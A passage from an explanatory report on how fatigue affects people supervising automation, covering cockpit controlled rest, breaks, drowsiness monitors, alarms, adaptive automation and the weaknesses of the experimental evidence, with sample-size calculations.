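EASA permits controlled rest when a pilot is unexpectedly tired and the workload allows it. Its guidance limits the rest to 45 minutes, with about 30 minutes of sleep, and the pilot should not take control for 20 minutes afterward. Roelen and colleagues found that a quarter of the reported sleeps lasted longer than 30 minutes. They also heard that pilots don't always observe the recovery period, and noted that the guidance doesn't cover what to do if an emergency interrupts it.

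In about 2018, the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation also listed Australia, Bolivia, Canada, China, Israel, New Zealand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as places where some or all operators may use controlled rest. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2019) require private operators that use it to have a formal program and trained crews.

The FAA has never approved cockpit naps, known as controlled rest, for airlines, according to the aviation blog Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2025). The agency lets pilots sleep in flight only when there are enough extra crew to keep two others on the flight deck. The US Air Force and Coast Guard do permit controlled rest, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

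The FAA co-sponsored the NASA experiment, and a working group drafted guidance based on it. According to FAA committee papers, the Allied Pilots Association, a union, strongly objected to naps on flight decks with only two pilots. The FAA later considered including controlled rest in its current duty rules but left it out, according to the magazine Flying.

The main dispute over planned cockpit naps is how many pilots stay awake. In the NASA experiment two people stayed awake and could check each other, but on most modern airliners only one would be left to stay awake, as on the Batik Air flight. Supporters reply that pilots fall asleep whether or not the rules allow it, and that a planned nap at least makes someone else clearly responsible for the aircraft.

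Permitting controlled rest can also turn it from an emergency measure into a habit. In *Controlled Rest on the Flight Deck* (2023), the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, says the practice should be exceptional and that routine use is a sign of an underlying fatigue problem. Yet 74% of the German pilots in the 2025 union survey called napping on duty routine, and Roelen and colleagues found that pilots took almost 30% of controlled rests to prevent fatigue they expected.

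The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), a notice in force since August, describes an agreement that lets air traffic controllers nap during recuperative breaks if staffing and workload permit, but not in the rooms where they control aircraft. In an experiment reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Effects of Napping on ATC Night-shift Performance* (2000), naps of 45 or 120 minutes made controllers more vigilant on a simulated night shift, though the controllers had some difficulty getting up after naps of either length.

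People can also nap before work. If the control room operator had slept from 3 to 5 p.m., when many people feel sleepy, she would have been awake for 12 hours instead of 21 by 5 a.m.

### Breaks and task rotation

A break lets attention recover, and rotation replaces a dull task with a different one. Most of the decline in vigilance occurs within half an hour, so a break every three or four hours would come too late to prevent it, though it could still relieve boredom and sleepiness.

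Breaks may do less to change habits of reliance, since in Zhang and colleagues' experiment they did not stop overreliance from growing among the people who saw explanations. Planting an occasional error might work better.

A lone operator can't take a break unless someone else watches the machine. The FAA made this point about aircraft in July 2026, when it proposed that state meal and rest break laws not apply to crews in flight. The agency argues that crew members must remain available for safety duties, although they could still rest informally (The National Law Review, *FAA Proposes Rule to Preempt State Meal and Rest Break Laws*, 2026).

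Each change of operator is also briefly risky, because the person taking over doesn't yet know what the machine has been doing. Drivers returning to manual control took about six seconds to look at the speedometer, and control room operators have far more to check. Frequent rotation works better where people can overlap for a few minutes.

Casner and Schooler's results suggest another form of rotation, in which pilots swap roles during a long cruise. Pilots' minds wandered about twice as often when they were monitoring as when they were flying with automation. Swapping would divide the monitoring between them, though it would not reduce the total.

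### Giving a supervisor something else to do

If monotony causes passive fatigue, a second task might prevent it. Matthews describes two driving experiments in his slides on managing fatigue. People received messages during the drive, and some were in a self-driving car. An emergency occurred after the automation had switched off.

| | Effect on how people felt | Effect on emergency response |
|---|---|---|
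| **Answering text messages by typing or speaking** | More distress and less engagement, especially when typing | Faster after automation, slower after manual driving |
| **Phone conversation or trivia game** | Smaller loss of engagement | No effect |

The tasks that kept people engaged did not speed up their reactions, and the ones that did were stressful. A fleet manager who chose between these measures by asking drivers how they felt would pick the trivia game, even though it did not improve their emergency response.

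Matthews is unsure whether spoken replies to texts are a practical remedy. The experiments tested people after they had taken back control, so they don't show whether someone reading a text would notice the automation's mistake while it was still driving. A driver supervising a Level 2 car has to watch the road, which she can't do while reading messages. Listening and talking interfere less with her view, but they didn't make drivers any quicker in Matthews's second experiment.

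A better second task might be part of the job. The operator could record a pressure reading every ten minutes, which would keep her occupied and make her look at a gauge that might reveal a silent fault. The students in the space capsule had a similar duty and kept it up through the night, but the experiment didn't test whether it helped.

### Systems that watch the driver

Carmakers mainly detect drowsiness in two ways. Software can look for drifting within the lane, or for long periods without steering corrections followed by sudden jerks. Cameras can track the driver's blinks, head position and gaze. A common measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids are at least 80% closed. In the two-hour drone simulation by Matthews and his colleagues, eye-tracking measures indicated growing fatigue.

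Steering signals are much less useful for detecting drowsiness when the car steers itself. They may also mislead after automation has switched off, since drivers in Saxby and colleagues' study steered steadily but braked slowly. Cameras still work during automated driving, but their software has to consider the previous minute or so, because a drowsy driver's eyes may be open at any given moment.

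European rules treat drowsiness and distraction separately. A warning system for drowsiness and low attention became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022, according to DM News (2026). Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU must also warn distracted drivers (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). The French government site Service-Public (2026) describes a system with a camera behind the steering wheel and an audible alert. A drowsy driver may keep facing the road, so a system designed to detect distraction won't necessarily detect her drowsiness.

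False alarms depend as much on the driver's condition as on the quality of the sensor. For example, a hypothetical system might detect 80% of the minutes in which a driver is dangerously drowsy and sound a false alarm in 1% of the minutes in which she is alert.

| In 1,000 minutes of driving | Drowsy minutes | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
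| **Daytime** | 5 | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| **After a short night** | 100 | 80 | 9 | 90% |

Most of the system's alarms are false by day but correct at night, when they matter. A driver who has learned to ignore them on daytime trips may also ignore them at night, much as clinicians dismiss reminders they have dismissed before. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but also delay or lose some real ones.

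A driver can come to rely on the monitor too. If she expects the car to wake her, she has less reason to stop for a rest.

### Alarms and judging first

A clear alarm is one of the few measures with some evidence that it helps tired people check automation. Clegg and colleagues' students, tested in the early morning, were slower or less reliable only when nothing prompted them. But an alarm only sounds for what its sensors detect, so it doesn't prevent omission errors when the sensor itself fails.

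An alarm for a sleeping operator also has to reach someone else. A ship's bridge alarm is designed to do this, but it was off on the NCL Salten and the Kairit. If switching on the autopilot also switched on the alarm, crews could not forget to turn it on.

Another option is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An operator would enter the likely fault, and the aid would then display its diagnosis. She would have to open some readings first, and any disagreement would be obvious to her and her supervisor. This takes extra time in an emergency, and a tired operator may enter a guess to get past the screen.

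Making a judgment before seeing advice may not undo the effect of sleep loss. In an experiment by Häusser and colleagues, all the students guessed before seeing the advice, and sleep loss still led them to give the weaker adviser more weight. Guessing first may still have reduced the influence of bad advice, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first for comparison. Guessing first may also help more in a control room, where people can look things up.

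### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation changes how much work the machine does according to the operator's condition. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: sensors track signals such as heart rate and pupil size, software uses them to estimate workload or fatigue, and the system takes over tasks or gives them back.

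Vogl and colleagues tested two design choices with 24 US Army aviators, who managed several simulated flight tasks at once. In some sessions the system took over a task automatically, and in others the aviator decided whether to hand it over. The display either explained what the automation was doing and why, or gave no explanation.

Aviators who made handoffs to the automation voluntarily understood the situation better and calibrated their reliance on it better. They also spent less time watching tasks the automation was already handling. Explanations increased aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring the system. A plain display with voluntary handoffs worked best, and Vogl and colleagues recommend it as the default, with explanations available on demand.

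The software responded to workload, and the experiment was not designed to compare tired and rested aviators. Voluntary handoffs may suit tired people less well. Neubauer and colleagues' drivers could choose when to use automation but were no less fatigued, and Matthews concludes that designers should not trust drivers to manage it themselves. Explanations could also be more of a burden at 4 a.m., when reading a screen takes more effort.

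TRACLabs was developing adaptive automation aimed more directly at tired people, such as astronauts, who commonly report sleep problems, and flight controllers, who work irregular schedules. But the company's web page gives no results.

A system that takes on more work whenever it detects fatigue could make matters worse. An operator overwhelmed by six alarms needs the machine to do more, but one who is nodding off on a quiet night may need it to do less, because her last few tasks are keeping her awake. The system would need to measure recent workload as well as fatigue to tell these cases apart.

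### Choosing how much to automate at night

A more automated aid helps tired operators maintain routine performance, but they may struggle more when it stops working, as the Berlin students who used one did.

Suppose the more automated aid saves an operator 30 seconds on each of ten faults per night shift, or 300 seconds per shift. It fails once in 50 shifts, and she then takes ten minutes longer to recover than with a simpler aid, which averages 12 seconds per shift. The more automated aid is the better choice unless a second lost during a failure does more than 25 times as much harm as a second lost on a routine fault (300 ÷ 12).

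If tiredness raises the saving to 45 seconds per fault and the extra recovery time to 20 minutes, the threshold falls to about 19 (450 ÷ 24). In this example, more automation saves more time at night, but the case for it is weaker because the time lost to a failure has grown by a larger proportion. All of these figures are invented, and the Berlin evidence for slower recovery is marginal.

How much to automate therefore depends on what could happen in the minutes after the aid fails. In a warehouse, a slow recovery delays some parcels, so the more automated aid is probably worth having. In a chemical plant, a tank could overflow in those minutes. A plant manager could still use the more automated aid if a rested colleague is close enough to take over, but an operator working alone would probably be safer with an aid that diagnoses the fault and leaves the repair to her.

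## How strong is the direct evidence, and what would a better experiment need?

The direct evidence on whether fatigue changes how people use automation comes from about eight studies. Only two recorded whether people checked the aid's output, and both tested students on the same simulation.

| Study | People | Kind of fatigue | Aid | What the study recorded | Result for tired people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
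| **Berlin space capsule** | 32 students | Over 20 hours awake, tested from 4 a.m. | Fault diagnosis, with or without automatic repair | Readings opened, wrong diagnoses followed | Checked more, followed the wrong diagnosis less |
| **Clegg and colleagues** | 49 students | 5 a.m. session, no lost night | Fault diagnosis with suggested steps | Checks before and after a fault | Monitored more, repairs no more accurate |
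| **Smith and colleagues** | 36 military sonar operators | At least 24 hours awake | Highlighted targets | Detection accuracy, trust | Accuracy steady, trust fell |
| **Florida drones** | 131 students | Two hours on task | Recommendations about images | Agreement with the aid | Fell on the harder task, no clear trend on the easier one |
| **Matthews's hour-long drone simulation** | 101 students | Low engagement, self-rated | Drone automation | How often people followed the aid | No link with engagement |
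| **Wilson and colleagues** | 22 Army drone operators | Long duty day, self-rated fatigue | Target alerts | Trust ratings | More trust in the accurate aid, less in the inaccurate one |
| **Neubauer and colleagues** | 184 drivers, 93 with a choice | Self-rated fatigue on arrival | Self-driving mode | Whether drivers turned it on | More likely to turn it on |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | 47 people | 50 tasks in one session or with breaks | Predicted occupations | Wrong predictions accepted | Rose in three of four conditions, including one with breaks |

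The table leaves out the flight-distance experiment, because its advisers were presented as human, and the robot arm experiment, because students could not refuse the robot's help. It also leaves out the tests of drivers taking back control, because they mainly measured how well people intervened.

The eight studies are also not fully independent. Matthews and his collaborators ran three of them, and both studies that found more checking used the same life-support simulation. Any quirk of that simulation that encourages tired people to click on readings would affect both results.

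### Weaknesses the studies share

More than half of the roughly 600 participants were students. Neither study of professionals reported how carefully the participants checked the aid, so none of the eight studies shows whether tired professionals check carefully. Professionals may check better than students because they know what a real fault looks like, but they may also check less because they have worked for years with an aid that rarely fails.

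None of the studies tested people after several short nights. Clegg and colleagues used an early-morning session as a stand-in for lost sleep, including repeated short nights, because early-morning fatigue was the easiest kind to arrange. The extra checking seen in Berlin after one long night may not occur in people who are always a little short of sleep and don't notice their own decline.

In both life-support experiments, the researchers warned participants that the aid could fail and told them to verify its diagnoses. Rested and tired students heard the same warning, so it alone can't explain the difference between them. But the difference may have depended on the warning, because it made checking part of the main job, which tired people tend to protect.

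Researchers also face a trade-off when they plant errors. A single failure per person gives little data, but if the aid fails often, people learn to distrust it during the same hours in which they tire. The studies by the Berlin team and by Clegg and colleagues had too few errors, while the sonar and Florida drone studies mixed the effects of fatigue with those of practice.

### Different measures, all called reliance

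A US Army experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, an aviator managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable.

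The software logged three kinds of behavior. Delegation meant turning the automation on unprompted, and compliance meant turning it on after a prompt that appeared when performance dropped. Reliance was the share of time the automation was on.

Aviators who said they trusted automation more did not use it more on any of the three measures. The experiment had only 17 people, so it could have missed any link that wasn't strong. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the trust ratings from the sonar and Army drone studies as evidence of what tired operators do.

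Aviators' decisions to delegate depended more on the task than on trust. They delegated the fuel-management task in 59 of 68 trials and the tracking task in 51, but the task of watching for warning lights in only 24. Clegg and colleagues' students did worse on this kind of monitoring task at 5 a.m. If tired aviators have the same preferences, they will keep the task that fatigue harms most. Ranes and colleagues did not vary fatigue, so their experiment can't test this.

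Even within their report, "reliance" has two meanings. A table of recommended measures defines it as not trying to override the automation, even when it makes mistakes. An aviator who leaves the automation on throughout and corrects each of its errors would score high on the logged measure but low by the table's definition. In the Florida experiment, the comparable measure was how often students agreed with the aid. A meta-analysis that averaged these results would combine different behaviors.

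### How many people would it take?

Suppose researchers want to know whether sleep loss reduces commission errors from 44%, the daytime rate in Berlin, to 25%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is called the power of the experiment. They also usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average, the number of people needed in each group is:

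n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With error rates of 0.44 and 0.25, the numerator is about 3.50 and the denominator is 0.0361, so each group needs about 97 people. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and requires about 108 per group.

The Berlin experiment had 16 people per group. If the true error rates were 44% and 25%, Fisher's test would give a significant result only about 11% of the time. For that chance to reach 80%, the true error rate at night would have to be about 2% instead of 25%.

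Small experiments also overestimate the effects they detect. With 16 people per group, the smallest gap that can be significant is five errors in one group and none in the other, or 31 percentage points. If the true drop were 19 points, the Berlin team could have found a significant result only by overestimating it. The drop they observed, 37.5 points, may therefore be much larger than the real one.

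Wilson and colleagues had a similar problem when measuring trust. They planned for 34 operators because earlier research suggested that changing an aid's accuracy would have a large effect (d = 1.0). They recruited 22, and the effect they found was below 0.2. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 390 people per group.

Researchers have failed to repeat one finding about fatigue. In an earlier experiment, Griffiths and colleagues found that when a highly automated aid failed, people responded about five seconds faster for each point their fatigue rose above their own average. This applied only to people who were generally less tired than the others. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports a later experiment in which fatigue had no effect on how people took over from the automation. The paper argues that researchers should publish failed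 replications, because otherwise later reviews will overestimate the effect.

### Why accident and shift records can't settle it

Accident reports cover professionals, chronic short sleep and aids that people have used for years, all of which the experiments lack. But they describe only the occasions when something went wrong, so they don't show how common fatigue is when nothing does. For example, investigators might find that the officer on watch was badly short of sleep in 40 of 100 accidents in which a crew failed to notice a problem with the autopilot. If 40% of officers on uneventful watches are equally tired, fatigue adds no risk. If only 10% are, the odds of such an accident are six times higher for tired officers ((0.4 ÷ 0.6) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9)).

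Researchers could fill that gap by surveying ordinary watches on similar ships, but they would still have to rule out other causes. On a ship with too few officers, people are more tired and there are fewer colleagues to notice a mistake, and either could explain the higher odds.

Hospital records include uneventful shifts, but their main problem is that the patients, the workload and the staff on duty all change with the hour. The records also usually show whether a clinician accepted the software's advice but not whether the advice was right. If acceptance rises at 4 a.m., it may be because clinicians are tired or because the software gives better advice about the patients who arrive then.

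Records of night work also lack a rested group, since almost everyone on duty at 4 a.m. is at the circadian low. Researchers have to create one, which can be difficult even with volunteers, as it was in the Army drone study.

### What recent reviews say about fatigue

A limited search found no review published since 2024 that assesses whether fatigue changes automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. In their summary, they list factors such as expertise, knowledge of AI and the difficulty of checking its output, but not fatigue.

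Their search would have missed most of the direct evidence anyway. They looked for journal articles from January 2015 onward that mentioned working with AI or explaining it, and they used no search terms for sleep or fatigue. The Berlin experiment was too old to qualify, and they excluded conference papers such as the one by Clegg and colleagues.

Romeo and Conti also summarize two earlier reviews, Goddard and colleagues (2012) and Lyell and Coiera (2017). The factors they list from these reviews include experience, confidence, workload and time pressure, but again not fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

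Of these factors, time pressure is the most like fatigue, since both make checking harder. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites one study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less, and suggests that the effect varies with the task. The effect of fatigue may vary too, in which case an experiment on one task would not show how fatigue affects reliance on automation in others.

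### A better experiment

A better experiment would test professionals on a realistic version of their own job. Smith and colleagues, for example, inserted artificial targets into sonar recordings from practice missions and gave their aid the same kinds of errors as the real one. Engineers could similarly replay records from a real chemical plant with faults added.

Researchers could then vary short sleep and shift length separately. For two weeks, half of the operators would spend eight hours a day in bed and the other half five. Within each half, some would work from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. and others from 5 p.m. to 5 a.m. Everyone would get up at 3 p.m. and take the same test from 3 to 5 a.m., so any difference between the four groups would come from short sleep or a long shift, not from time of day or time awake. Everyone would first need enough practice with the aid, while rested, for their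 habits to settle.

The aid should fail about as often as a real one does. Suppose it were wrong 5% of the time and each operator took seven nightly two-hour tests in the second week. At the Berlin pace of nine faults an hour, each operator would see 126 faults and about six wrong diagnoses. Some of the planted errors should be hard to spot, because obvious mistakes damage trust the most. The aid should also miss some faults entirely, since sleep loss probably harms people's ability to notice faults unprompted more than their ability to check a diagnosis.

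Six failures per person do not provide as much information as six people, because someone who is careless once will often be careless again. If m is the number of failures per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's responses to them, the number of people needed falls from 97 to:

97 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ÷ m

With six failures and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the experiment would need about 40 people per group. Each additional failure reduces that number by less, and at this correlation it cannot fall below about 29.

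Comparing all the short sleepers with all the others would therefore take about 80 operators. Testing whether a long shift does more harm to people who are short of sleep would take about 320, if that extra harm is also 19 points, because comparing two differences takes four times as many people as measuring one difference of the same size. No study of tired professionals has come close to 320 participants, so several laboratories would probably have to share the work, as psychologists did to test ego depletion. People grow more suspicious after the first failure, so their error rate would probably fall below 44% from then on. Both sample sizes may therefore be too low, and researchers should analyze the first failure separately.

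Many of the measurement tools already exist. The Army software logs how people use automation, and the Berlin simulation logs what they check. With both, researchers could report use and checking separately. They should also score acceptance of correct and wrong advice separately, and have participants diagnose some faults without an aid to show how much fatigue affects diagnosis itself.

The conditions should also resemble a normal shift. Ranes and colleagues excluded anyone who had consumed caffeine in the previous 16 hours, which makes sense for measuring heart rate but not for studying night work. Operators should be free to drink coffee, and the researchers should record how much they drink. Operators should also get the instructions their employer normally gives, with no extra warning about the aid. A separate group could receive a warning, to test whether it produces the extra checking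 seen in Berlin.

Finally, the researchers should preregister the experiment by publishing their main measure, exclusion rules and planned analysis before they collect any data. In the Army drone study, for example, a published plan would have fixed the boundaries between levels of fatigue before anyone knew which boundaries gave the most striking result.
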